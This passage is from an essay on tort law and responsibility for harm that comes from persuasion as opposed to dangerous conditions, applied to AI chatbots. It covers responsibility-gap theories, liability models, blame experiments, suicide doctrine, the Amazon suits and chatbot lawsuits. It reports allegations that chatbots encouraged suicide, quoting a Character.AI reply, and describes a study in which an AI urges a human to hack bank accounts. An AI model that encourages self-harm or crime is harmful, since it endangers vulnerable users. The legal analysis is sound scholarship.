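Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. People are traditionally responsible for the machines they make or operate. But when a machine keeps learning, its maker cannot in principle predict what it will do, and Matthias held that we cannot fairly blame people for what they could neither predict nor control. If the machine can't be responsible either, nobody is. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

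Most of the debate since then has concerned self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, though *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* applies the argument to chatbots. The argument is somewhat plausible at first in this case, because no engineer could have predicted the exact sentence the younger man read.

A common reply is that there is no responsibility gap when developers are careless, because those who skip obvious precautions are negligent. *Mele's Digital Zygote* reports Peter Königs's view that such a gap can exist only where the harm comes from neither carelessness nor malice. The article objects that negligence depends on foreseeability, which neural networks seem to undermine. It also considers the argument that, if the field had accepted standards for training and testing, a developer who fell short of them would be blameworthy whether or not he foresaw the result.

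The objection about foreseeability proves less than it seems to, because a maker can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing each instance. A landowner cannot know which walker will fall or when, but he can know that an unfenced drop beside a busy path will kill somebody eventually. Similarly, a company with millions of users can be practically certain that some of them are suicidal, and it can test how its chatbot responds to people who seem to be. Matthias's argument may excuse the company for one unpredictable sentence, but not for releasing the system without checking for sentences of that kind.

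Control may also be less of a problem for chatbots than for some other machines. Woollard describes Nyholm's suggestion that if human overseers can still adjust a system or switch it off, it acts as their subordinate and they are responsible for it as a superior would be. A company keeps that power if it runs a chatbot on its own servers, but largely gives it up if it lets people download the model.

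In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener accepts that AI makes responsibility difficult but argues that "gap" is the wrong word, because there is too much responsibility rather than too little. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* defends treating AI systems as we treat a car that breaks down, as things it makes no sense to resent, and concludes that they leave our ordinary judgements of responsibility intact. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines the idea that somebody could close a gap by declaring that they take responsibility. A chatbot company could do this before anyone is hurt, although it has a reason not to, since it would then have to answer for any harm.

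There may still be a gap in the case of the careful company that missed a rare and unforeseeable failure. That gap isn't very mysterious, because nobody deserves blame either if a landowner's sound fence collapses in an earthquake and a walker falls. The walker's family may still want somebody to pay, and the law often makes people pay without blaming them.

### Animals, employees and defective products

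Long before computers, courts had to deal with harm from active sources that would not pay damages themselves. They developed different rules for dangerous animals, employees and defective products, and each set of rules could partly serve as a model for chatbots.

| Model | Who pays | Must the payer be at fault? | What else must the victim show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous animal | The owner or keeper | No, but with a domestic animal he must usually have known, or had reason to know, of its unusual dangerous tendency | That the harm came from the dangerous tendency |
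| Employee | The employer | No, but the employee must have committed a legal wrong | That the wrong fell within the scope of the job |
| Defective product | The manufacturer, and often the seller | Often not, though many American design claims ask whether a reasonable safer design was available | That the product was defective and the defect caused the harm |

The rule about animals fits a chatbot rather well. A dog acts and responds to the person in front of it, but it can't be guilty of anything. If its owner knows that it attacks people, American law generally holds him liable for an attack, however carefully he kept it. By analogy, a company would become strictly liable once it learned that its chatbot tended to encourage suicidal users. But the rule developed from cases of bites and kicks, where the victim makes no decision. It also makes the animal's keeper liable, and someone who downloads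 a model and runs it at home looks more like its keeper than the company does.

Treating the chatbot as an employee preserves the comparison with a human persuader. If a helpline worker urges a suicidal caller to go ahead, we first ask whether the worker behaved wrongly and then whether the helpline must pay. A court could ask whether the same message would have been negligent coming from a person, without deciding what goes on inside the machine. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that an employer takes on all of the employee's share of the fault. In one Pennsylvania case, a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two, which put the employer at 64%, above the 60% threshold at which it could be liable for all the damages. Nguyen and colleagues add that a matching rule for AI would stop companies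 from replacing staff with software to escape liability.

The product model treats an AI system as a product that may be defective, not as a persuader. Its classic defence is Justice Roger Traynor's opinion in a 1944 California case, in which he argued that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across everyone who buys the product. As Nguyen and colleagues note, the European Union applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, while no American state has enacted a strict liability rule specifically for AI. Some American judges have nevertheless let families sue over chatbots under existing product law. It is hard to define a defect in a system that writes a different reply for every user. A single bad sentence may not be enough, but a steady tendency to endorse dangerous plans looks much more like a faulty design.

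Under all of these models, a company can be liable without proof that it wanted anyone hurt, so they give little support to making it pay more for harm caused by persuasion. For example, an employer pays for an employee's bad driving on the same basis as for his bad advice.

### California's limit on blaming the machine

A company might try to avoid all of these rules by arguing that the AI system was responsible. Air Canada argued similarly that its website's chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument because a company is responsible for everything on its website, including a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

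California has since barred the argument by statute. Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code and in effect since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Assemblywoman Maggy Krell defended her bill partly by citing cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

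California's AB 316, which bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, changes less than it may appear to. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had used that defence successfully. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would exclude evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. After Senate amendments in September 2025, the final text expressly allows all three. It also does not create strict liability, since plaintiffs must still prove every part of their case. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

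The third kind of evidence could matter most for the younger man's family. Although the company may not argue that the chatbot caused the harm, it may still argue that he did.

### Whom people blame for AI advice

Experiments give some idea of how jurors might respond. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people to rate, from −100 to 100, the responsibility of a driver and an AI assistant that warned of danger by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. When there was a crash, the assistant's rating was 47 points higher if it had been on than if it had been off, and the driver's was 28 points lower. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference. In a follow-up, 194 people read the same stories with the AI label removed, and switching the device on did not significantly change either rating.

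Participants described both kinds of device as tools, so people may assign responsibility to something they don't regard as an agent. The contrast is less sharp for the driver, whose rating also fell by 17 points in the smaller follow-up, but clear for the device, whose rating fell slightly instead of rising. After a crash, the active AI assistant was still rated 68 points below the driver.

Later studies compare AI advisers with human ones. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants judged someone who had followed advice to act selfishly. They shifted slightly more responsibility onto a human adviser than an AI one (37.8 points against 35.7), but the type of adviser explained very little of the variation in the ratings.

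Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found a much larger difference when the advice was an instruction to commit a crime. In one scenario, a human tells an AI system to make money by hacking bank accounts, and it does so. In another, the AI system gives a human the same instruction, and he carries it out. On a scale from 0 to 100, average blame for giving the instruction was 87 for the human and 57 for the AI system. Blame for the AI system dropped to about 25 when it told the human only to make money and the hacking was his own idea.

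The two results may differ because the 2025 study asked participants to divide responsibility between adviser and decision-maker, whereas Carro and Lagnado asked for a separate rating of each. Carro and Lagnado also tested human and AI instigators in separate experiments. Still, a score of 57 is much higher than people would give a passive hazard such as a cliff, so they seem to regard an AI system that urges a crime as something between a culprit and a hazard.

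Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the versions in which a human instructs the AI. Participants held the developer highly responsible, about equally whether it had ignored a test that revealed the danger or had run no test. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the human user but left those for the AI largely unchanged. Companies therefore have little reason to hope that people will excuse them because they also blame the AI.

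Describing an AI system as an agent might reduce the responsibility people assign to its maker. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a system whose dangerous health advice led to a death. Some read a version that made the AI the subject of active verbs, and others read one that presented it as the company's instrument. Petersen and Almor report that the active wording reduced the responsibility participants assigned to the company. But the evidence is shaky, because the company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording (72 against 69), and the reduction appears only in a statistical model that also accounts for participants' experience with AI.

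Nguyen and colleagues report the most worrying result for victims. They asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving AI, and 36% of those who passed the attention checks gave some fault to the AI system in at least one story. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked everyone to divide the fault again without it.

One participant had put 10% on the victim, 40% on the company that deployed the system, 35% on the user and 15% on the AI. If the company had absorbed the AI's share, a victim who lost $100,000 could have recovered $90,000 in a state that reduces damages by the victim's own percentage. Instead, the participant raised the victim's share to 25%, which would cut the recovery to $75,000.

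This was an extreme case, but in 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame went to the victim or the user. Part of that shift is arithmetic, since everyone else's percentage tends to rise when one party is removed. Compared with simply rescaling the original shares, blame still moved towards the victim or the user in 27% of the responses.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest letting victims collect their full damages from any careless company or user. That would help someone injured by another person's use of AI, particularly if the user had no money. It would do much less for the younger man's family, because he was both the user and the victim. Any blame shifted from the chatbot to him, as either user or victim, would reduce his family's compensation.

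## How tort law treats dangerous conditions and dangerous encouragement

The younger man's family would probably sue either the older rider or the maker of a chatbot for negligence, the part of tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful injury) that deals with carelessness. In an American court, the family would have to prove that the defendant owed the dead man a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was both a factual and a proximate cause of his death. A jury would then value the loss and divide responsibility for it. The walker's family would have to prove the same things against the landowner.

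The value of the loss depends on the victim and includes the earnings he would have shared with his family and, in many states, the loss of his company. If the walker and the younger man were alike in these respects, their losses should be valued about equally, even though one of them died at another man's urging. But persuasion can affect whether anyone has to pay and who that is.

The American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and professors, summarizes much of the relevant American case law in its Restatement of Torts, now in its third series. Courts do not have to follow the Restatement, but they often do.

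### Duty

Courts distinguish misfeasance, which worsens the victim's position by creating a risk, from nonfeasance, which is a failure to help. Under the third Restatement, a person whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care (section 7), while a person whose conduct has not created such a risk has no duty unless an exception applies (section 37). This differs slightly from the distinction between doing and allowing harm. A shop that sells a stunt motorbike creates a risk, but on Foot's test it only allows a resulting death.

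The general duty clearly covers a man who digs a pit across a path. It also covered the homeowners sued in *Thompson v. Kaczinski*, an Iowa case that Tort Report (2009) describes. They had left a dismantled trampoline unsecured near a road, a storm blew part of it into the road, and a driver crashed trying to avoid it. The trial judge held that they owed the driver no duty because they could not have foreseen the accident. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted section 7 and reversed, holding that the homeowners owed a duty because they had created a risk. It left foreseeability to the later steps.

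The landowner who inherited the quarry did not create the hazard, but possessing land brings duties. In many states, these depend on why the visitor was there. Customers and other invited visitors get the most protection, and adult trespassers get the least. The walker's family could therefore lose their case because she had strayed off the public path in the fog, even if the drop badly needed a fence.

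The doctrine of attractive nuisance gives children more protection. In *Sioux City & Pacific Railroad v. Stout* (1873), a six-year-old injured his foot while playing on an unlocked railway turntable, and the US Supreme Court upheld a verdict in his favour. Judges in later cases explained such rulings by treating the turntable as a lure, which made leaving it accessible equivalent to inviting the children in.

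Justice Holmes took that explanation literally in *United Zinc & Chemical Co. v. Britt* (1922). Two boys died after entering a pool of poisoned water on the company's land. Nobody had shown that they could see the pool before they trespassed, so it had not lured them there, and the company owed them nothing. Holmes wrote that "temptation is not invitation", although he accepted that exposing young children to something certain to attract them could have the same legal effect as an invitation.

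The modern rule, in section 339 of the second Restatement, does not require a lure. A landowner is liable if he has reason to know that children are likely to trespass near an artificial danger, if they are too young to understand it, if making it safe would cost little compared with the risk, and if he fails to take reasonable care. So courts once justified liability for a passive hazard by describing it as a kind of persuader, and later found that they could do without the description. What matters now is that a child cannot judge the danger. (Many courts think even fairly young children understand heights, so a sheer drop may not qualify.)

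Sellers often owe less than either the landowner or the older rider. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009), in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, point out that sellers have no general duty to refuse a sale because the buyer might misuse the goods. A garden shop, for example, may sell a lawnmower to a man it knows is irresponsible. Courts have also rejected claims that mobile phone makers should pay for crashes by distracted drivers, and that banks should pay when bad drivers crash cars the banks financed.

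Under an exception called negligent entrustment, people can be liable for letting someone plainly unfit use a dangerous thing they control, usually a car or a gun. Most states that have considered the question hold that a sale does not count, because the seller gives up control. A few courts disagree. The Vermont Supreme Court, for example, let an injured passenger sue both a dealer who had sold a car to an unlicensed driver and the great-aunt who had paid for it. But a shop assistant who sells a sound motorbike to a sober adult probably has no duty to ask what it is for.

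The older rider did more than stay out of the way, so he probably owes the ordinary duty of care. The best-known case on careless encouragement is the Supreme Court of California's *Weirum v. RKO General, Inc.* (1975). In July 1970, KHJ, a Los Angeles radio station with nearly half the local teenage audience, sent a disc jockey around the city and announced where he was going. The first listener to reach him and meet a condition, such as answering a question, won cash. Two teenagers who had missed the prize at one stop followed him towards the next at up to 80 miles an hour. One of them forced another car onto the central divider, where it overturned, killing the driver.

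The jury returned a $300,000 verdict against the other teenager and the station. KHJ appealed, arguing that it had no duty to control other people's driving. The court unanimously upheld the verdict. It classed the broadcast as misfeasance because the station had created the risk rather than merely failed to prevent it. It also rejected a free-speech defence, reasoning that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury merely because the defendant caused it with words.

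KHJ warned that shops would now be liable whenever customers hurried to a sale. The court answered that haste is an unavoidable side effect of a sale with limited stock, whereas KHJ had deliberately set up a race on public roads and kept urging people to be first. The comparison suggests that active encouragement matters when deciding whether there is a duty of care. But the court may simply have thought the race was far more dangerous than a sale, in which case an equally dangerous passive hazard might have led to the same result.

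### Breach

A defendant breaches the duty by taking an unreasonable risk. In *Weirum*, the court asked whether the danger was serious and likely enough to outweigh the usefulness of the conduct. It readily found the radio contest unreasonably risky, because the station could have entertained its listeners without a car chase.

The same weighing applies to the quarry. The older rider's breach is easier to prove than the landowner's because keeping quiet is less of a burden than putting up a fence. If the landowner only had to shut a gate, the landowner's breach would be as easy to prove as the rider's.

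Under Section 19 of the third Restatement of Torts, conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" misconduct by the victim or a third person. For example, a man who hands his car keys to a drunk friend is careless towards everyone on the road, although the friend does the driving. Inviting misconduct can certainly be careless too, since merely permitting it can be.

A product's design can also encourage dangerous behavior. In *Lemmon v. Snap, Inc.* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a Wisconsin crash that killed three young men, aged 17, 17 and 20. Their car had reached 123 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which displays the user's speed on a photo or video. The app gave users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and many users believed that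 recording 100 miles an hour would earn one.

Two of the families alleged that Snap knew or should have known about this belief from news articles, an online petition, at least three earlier accidents and another lawsuit. Snap had warned users not to use the filter while driving, but the families said the warnings did not work.

A lower court dismissed the case under section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet companies from liability as publishers of other people's material. The appeals court reversed because the families were suing Snap as the designer of the filter and the rewards, and manufacturers have a duty not to design unreasonably dangerous products. The court added that the families could not blame Snap for publishing other users' videos of speeding, even if those videos had encouraged the three men.

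The families treated encouragement to speed as a product defect, to be judged like a weak brake or a missing guard, and the court allowed this. They did not allege that Snap wanted anyone to drive at 100 miles an hour.

### Factual cause

Under the usual standard of proof, the evidence must persuade the jury that the defendant's wrongful conduct was more likely than not a cause of the injury (Robertson, 2009). Lawyers often express this as a likelihood above 50%.

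Suppose that, of 100 men in the younger man's position, 30 would jump without encouragement and 70 would jump if the older rider urged them. The urging then causes 40 of the 70 jumps, or 57%. If the jury knew nothing else, the family should win on this point. If 40 would have jumped anyway, the urging causes only 30 of the 70 jumps, or 43%, and the family should lose. In general, the urging has to more than double the chance of a jump, assuming it deters nobody. For the landowner, the equivalent question is whether a fence would have stopped more than half of the people who fall.

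The test is the same for dangerous conditions and dangerous encouragement, but the evidence usually differs. An engineer can say with some confidence whether a fence of a certain height would have stopped a lost walker. Nobody can rerun a conversation to see what the younger man would have done without it, so juries have to rely on messages, witnesses and timing. In *Lemmon*, the lower court had rejected the families' first complaint partly because they had not alleged a causal link between the filter and the crash. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether their second complaint was adequate, but it noted that the photo message sent just before the crash was circumstantial evidence of a link.

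Claims about hazards can fail at this step too, especially if the danger was obvious. CALI's *Negligence* includes an Oregon case about a man named Garrison, who had an accident at a county waste-transfer station. The court held that he and his wife already understood the danger, so the lack of a warning had not exposed them to any greater risk. A sign at the quarry would likewise have given the younger man no new information, though it might have saved the walker if she could read it in the fog.

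Under section 343A of the second Restatement, a landowner may be liable to an invited visitor for an obvious danger if he should have expected the harm anyway, perhaps because people have to pass the edge or something is likely to distract them. A guard rail can also prevent accidents that a warning cannot.

### Proximate cause

The third Restatement replaces the term "proximate cause" with "scope of liability", partly because, as H2O notes, the defendant's act is often not the one nearest to the injury. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In a standard example, a man carelessly hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The man was careless because the gun might go off, not because it was heavy, so he is not liable for the broken toe.

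Section 34 applies the same limit when a natural event or another person's act also contributes to the harm. This makes it hard for a persuader to blame the person he persuaded. Urging a man to jump is careless because he might jump, so if he does, the harm comes from the risk that made the urging careless. The court in *Weirum* reasoned this way about the teenage drivers, whose recklessness was the hazard that made the broadcast negligent.

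This comes close to reversing Glanville Williams's doctrine that a free and informed choice relieves everyone who acted earlier of responsibility. But the rule also applies to the makers of hazards. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a man in a telephone booth near a busy road saw a car coming towards him, but he said the door jammed when he tried to get out. The car hit the booth. The Supreme Court of California, citing *Weirum*, held that a jury should decide whether the companies responsible for the booth could have foreseen the crash, even though the driver was allegedly drunk.

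Other states are more willing to let later wrongdoing end liability. In a case where teenagers stole a taxi its driver had left unattended and hit a pedestrian with it, the Connecticut Supreme Court (2019) held that a third person's criminally reckless conduct can be a superseding cause. A third person's ordinary carelessness no longer has that effect in Connecticut.

Goldberg and Zipursky think the Restatement misdescribes the law. They imagine a car that stalls on a railway line because of a manufacturing defect. In one version, a train driver sees it in time to stop but runs it over out of malice. In another, a sinkhole swallows it. Section 34 excuses the manufacturer in both versions because the event was unforeseeable. Goldberg and Zipursky object that courts often don't hold people liable for someone else's wrongdoing even when it was foreseeable.

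They cite cases against gun manufacturers, whom American courts largely refused to hold liable for shootings, and against the hosts of private parties. In the Canadian case *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), a guest with a known drinking problem drove home drunk, killing one person and injuring three others. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that the hosts owed the victims no duty of care. It reasoned that the hosts had not solicited or taken part in the drunk driving, and that a guest does not "park his autonomy at the door".

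Goldberg and Zipursky argue that courts make an earlier wrongdoer pay for harm that someone else inflicts only on one of three grounds. The first actor may have joined in the second actor's wrong, for instance by hiring him or racing against him. The first actor's conduct may have been dangerous whether or not anyone else misbehaved, as when a driver leaves his wrecked car sticking into the road. Or the first actor may have had a special duty to protect the victim, as a railway has towards its passengers.

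Goldberg and Zipursky put *Weirum* in the first group. A dissenting judge in the lower court had said the teenagers became "performers in a show", and they think the station was barely different from a participant in a drag race. On their account, persuasion can make someone liable. A host who only provides beer is not responsible for his guests' driving, but one who invites them to a remote cabin to get them as drunk as possible might be. The pit-digger is liable for a different reason, because a pit is dangerous even to careful walkers. A seller who merely supplies the means usually falls outside all three groups.

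The disagreement matters more to sellers than to persuaders or people who dig pits, because the latter two can be liable under either theory. It also concerns whether a defendant is liable, and neither theory increases the victim's damages because of how the harm occurred.

Intention affects liability more clearly. Under section 33 of the third Restatement, a person who intentionally causes harm is liable for it even if it was unlikely. Someone who acts intentionally or recklessly is also liable for a wider range of harms than a careless person, depending on how blameworthy he was and how serious a harm he intended or threatened. He is still not liable for a harm if his conduct did not increase the risk of it. These rules extend the liability of a persuader who wants his listener dead and equally that of a landowner who leaves the fence down because he wants someone to die.

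### The suicide rule

For a long time, American courts treated suicide differently from other foreseeable acts. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Co.* (1881), a train collision injured Charles Scheffer so badly that, according to his executors, he lost his sanity. He killed himself about eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act was the proximate cause of his death, and that neither his insanity nor his suicide was a natural or probable result of the railway's negligence.

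Courts soon made an exception, often called "irresistible impulse", for people who could not control what they did. In *Arsnow v. Red Top Cab Co.* (1930), a taxi had badly injured a man who later killed himself. Washington's highest court accepted that a careless driver could be liable if the victim acted in a delirium, or on an uncontrollable impulse from a mental condition that the injuries caused. The man's widow lost because she could not prove either. The exception requires courts to separate people who could not control their actions from people who chose to die, but few suicidal people fit clearly into either group.

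Another exception covers people with a duty to guard against suicide. In *Hunt v. King County* (1971), a Washington appeals court held that a hospital could not avoid liability by pointing to a patient's suicide attempt, because it knew of the risk and had a duty to protect him from it.

A California court went further when the defendant meant to cause suffering. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a widow alleged that several people had deliberately threatened and humiliated her husband until he killed himself. The court held that someone who intentionally causes serious mental distress can be liable for a suicide if the distress was a substantial factor in it, even if the victim did not act on an irresistible impulse. A negligent defendant could be liable only if the victim had acted on such an impulse.

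*Tate* helps separate persuasion from intention. It was enough for the widow to show that the defendants meant to make her husband suffer. She did not have to show that anyone had urged him to die or wanted him to. On the same reasoning, a careless persuader who did not mean to cause distress would get the negligence rule, which is more lenient to defendants, even if his words had more influence on the victim.

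English law has moved away from the older view in a different way. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a machine at a car factory had struck Thomas Corr on the head and severed most of his ear. He developed severe depression and killed himself almost six years later. The House of Lords held his employer liable for the death. Lord Bingham had written in *Kennedy* a few months earlier that a free and informed choice breaks the chain of causation. He explained that Corr's choice was not free and informed, because the accident had caused the depression that impaired his judgement. Liability did not require Corr to have been legally insane. Only one of the five judges would have reduced the damages for his part in his own death.

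In both Corr and Scheffer, a dangerous machine or train caused an injury that led to a suicide, and nobody persuaded the injured person to do anything. The older rule distinguished persuaders from hazards only indirectly, if at all, because persuaders are more likely to intend the distress.

### The Amazon suits

Families of people who killed themselves with a toxic chemical have recently tested the suicide rule by suing Amazon, which sold the chemical to the public in a concentrated form. The families say this form has no legitimate household use. At least ten lawsuits on behalf of 28 families accuse the company of selling it carelessly, according to Halverson (2026).

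The first cases to reach Washington's highest court concerned four people aged between 17 and 27. Their families alleged that parents had warned Amazon since 2018 that people were using the chemical for suicide, and that Amazon kept selling it without checking buyers' ages. They also alleged that Amazon recommended other products that would assist a suicide, sent reminder emails to people who had looked at the chemical, and removed customer reviews in which bereaved relatives described what had happened.

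In 2024 the Washington Court of Appeals ordered the dismissal of the claims against Amazon, including negligence and product liability. The law firm Dechert (2024) notes that the recommendations "jarred" the judges, but they held that the recommendations were not misrepresentations under existing law. Relying on *Arsnow*, the court held that Amazon was not responsible for the suicides, even though it owed its customers reasonable care.

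On 19 February 2026, in *Scott v. Amazon.com, Inc*, the Washington Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision, holding that suicide is not automatically a superseding cause in a claim of this kind. The court distinguished *Arsnow* because a taxi driver would not have expected his carelessness to lead to a suicide, whereas the families say Amazon knew about exactly that risk. The reasoning closely resembles section 29. A court can accept it and still think *Scheffer* correct, because the risk that passengers might later kill themselves is not why a railway must avoid collisions.

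Amazon argued that the danger was obvious and that there was no principled way to decide how much misuse should oblige a shop to stop selling a product. The second argument has some force, because many ordinary goods can be lethal, and a duty that began with a single known death could force shops to stop selling many of them. The court answered only that Amazon can raise misuse as a defence later. Its ruling lets the case proceed without deciding whether Amazon was careless or caused any of the deaths.

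The majority treated the recommendations as part of the alleged carelessness. One concurring judge gave them more weight. The judge thought that selling the chemical without precautions after learning how vulnerable people were using it was at least negligent, but that recommending it alongside the other products could be reckless or even intentional. The judge compared the recommendations to a shop putting the products together on one shelf. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court had treated recommendation algorithms as passive, but that case was about aiding and abetting, which requires much more than carelessness.

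Justice Mungia, in another concurrence, wanted to abolish the suicide rule. He argued that people choose suicide under such pain that the law should not treat the choice as voluntary, just as it does not treat a confession under torture that way. He cited research suggesting that many people who attempt suicide realise immediately that they do not want to die, and the families alleged that all four victims had sought help or shown that they wanted to stop. A third opinion agreed with most of this, but instead of one rule for every suicide, it would let juries decide in each case whether the choice was voluntary enough to relieve the defendant of liability. That seems the better view, because some people who end their lives have thought clearly about it for a long time, and others are in a crisis that will soon pass.

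None of the opinions suggested that the families should receive more if Amazon had encouraged the purchases than if it had merely stocked the product. The first concurrence treats Amazon's recommendations as relevant because they could show a worse state of mind.

### Dividing the damages

Under the old American rule of contributory negligence, a victim who was even slightly at fault usually recovered nothing. Most states now use comparative fault, which reduces damages by the victim's share of responsibility. Goldberg and Zipursky count roughly two thirds of states as using a "modified" version, in which a victim still recovers nothing if their share is too large. The threshold is usually either at least half or more than half.

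In one example, a ski resort carelessly marks an expert slope as suitable for beginners. A novice discovers the mistake and sees an easy way down, but says life is too short not to take chances, skis the slope anyway, and breaks both legs. He will probably recover nothing, either because he knowingly accepted the risk or because he was more than half at fault. The younger man's family might also recover nothing if he fully understood the risk of the jump.

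The American Law Institute adopted a Restatement on apportionment in 1999. Section 8 lists two factors for a jury to consider when it assigns percentages of responsibility. The first is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including whether he knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. Persuasion is not a listed factor, but a persuader often knows more about the victim than a landowner does, and his words may have a strong connection to the victim's decision.

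Suppose the younger man's death causes a loss of $1 million and a jury finds that the older rider, the landowner and the shop were all legally responsible. The landowner knew that riders used the quarry but left the approach open, and the shop assistant knew that this customer could not control the bike. The percentages below are invented, and each defendant pays only their own share.

| What the jury finds | Younger man | Older rider | Landowner | Shop | Family receives |
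|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The older rider honestly but carelessly said the jump was safe | 40% | 35% | 20% | 5% | $600,000 |
| The older rider knew the run-up was too short and lied | 20% | 65% | 12% | 3% | $800,000 |
| The younger man had measured the run-up himself and knew the odds | 55% | 25% | 16% | 4% | Nothing in a modified system; $450,000 otherwise |

The lie raises the older rider's payment from $350,000 to $650,000 and the family's total by $200,000, although the death still counts as a $1 million loss. The family receives more because the jury holds the deceived man less responsible. The landowner and the shop pay less, although their conduct has not changed. If the walker had died instead and was not at fault, her family could recover the full $1 million from the landowner, even with no persuader involved.

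Some states also make defendants jointly and severally liable, so the family can collect everything the defendants owe from any one of them. Vandall, in *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment*, stresses that apportionment rules matter when there are several defendants and some may be bankrupt. If the lying rider has no money, the family gets only $150,000 where each defendant pays only his own share. Under full joint and several liability, it could collect the whole $800,000 from a landowner who was 12% responsible. The choice of rule can affect what a defendant pays far more than whether anyone persuaded the victim.

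### Punitive damages

Punitive damages, which juries sometimes add to compensation, are the nearest thing in tort law to giving some harms extra weight. They are meant to punish and deter, and most American states allow them only for conduct much worse than carelessness, such as malice or conscious disregard for other people's safety. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. It told courts to consider, among other things, whether the harm was physical and whether the defendant disregarded people's safety, acted out of malice, or used trickery.

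A persuader who lies to his victim fits that description well. If the older rider knew the run-up was too short, a jury might add $2 million in punitive damages to the $1 million loss. A persuader who honestly misjudged the distance would normally owe nothing extra, but a landowner might if he had watched several people fall and decided that compensating victims would cost less than building a fence. Punitive damages therefore depend on what the defendant knew and intended, and they are unavailable in some places. Washington's courts generally award them only when a statute authorises them, so even proof that Amazon had acted recklessly might not increase the total there.

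## Lawsuits and statutes about chatbots that encourage harm

Chatbot companies now face dozens of lawsuits, many of them for negligence and defective design. As of early December 2026, none of the suits described below had led to a decision on whether a chatbot caused a death, so the plaintiffs' claims about a chatbot's role in a death are still allegations.

Some plaintiffs say that a chatbot encouraged a harmful act. Others say that it supplied information that led to harm, or that the company knew of a danger and failed to warn anyone. Many complaints combine these accusations.

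| Suit | Main allegation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Encouraged a suicide | Settled in January 2026, after most claims survived a motion to dismiss |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | Encouraged a suicide | Pending in San Francisco, coordinated with similar suits |
| Florida State University suits | Encouraged a shooting or helped to plan it | OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the widow's suit |
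| Epilepsy suit against OpenAI | Gave dangerous medical advice | Filed in October 2026 |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | OpenAI failed to alert the police | OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss them |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI | All three, along with deceptive marketing | Filed in June 2026 |

### Suits about encouragement

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he began using Character.AI, an app on which people chat with AI characters, in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. *Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out her allegations. She says her son became addicted to the app and fell in love with a character based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. In his last messages, he promised to come home to the character and asked what it would say if he could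 come home right away. It answered, "please do my sweet king".

The reply doesn't mention death, and a stranger might take it for a line from a love story. It could still count as inducement under Hart and Honoré's criteria, which depend on what the listener understood. Whether the company was careless depends instead on whether it should have expected a lonely boy to understand a character that way.

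In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a legal wrong. Conway held that the defendants owed a duty of care because they had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. AI Laws, a legal blog, explains that she began from the rule that a duty arises whenever someone's conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk to others. The Iowa homeowners who left their trampoline by the road owed a duty for much the same reason. On this reasoning, the companies would owe a duty even if no character had urged anyone to do anything.

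Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which came closest to accusing the defendants of deliberate cruelty. According to the law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, she did not find the conduct outrageous and thought any such conduct was directed at Sewell, not his mother. The claims that treated the app as a dangerous product did better.

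Google also had to stay in the case, although it did not run the app. Conway accepted that Google might be liable for supplying a component and for aiding and abetting. Garcia alleged that before the founders left Google to start Character Technologies, Google staff had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Google argued that it had only provided services to the company. Conway distinguished the case from *Taamneh*, in which Twitter had offered terrorists the same service as everyone else, because Google had allegedly fitted its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. A supplier that knowingly gives enough help can therefore face a trial without having encouraged anyone.

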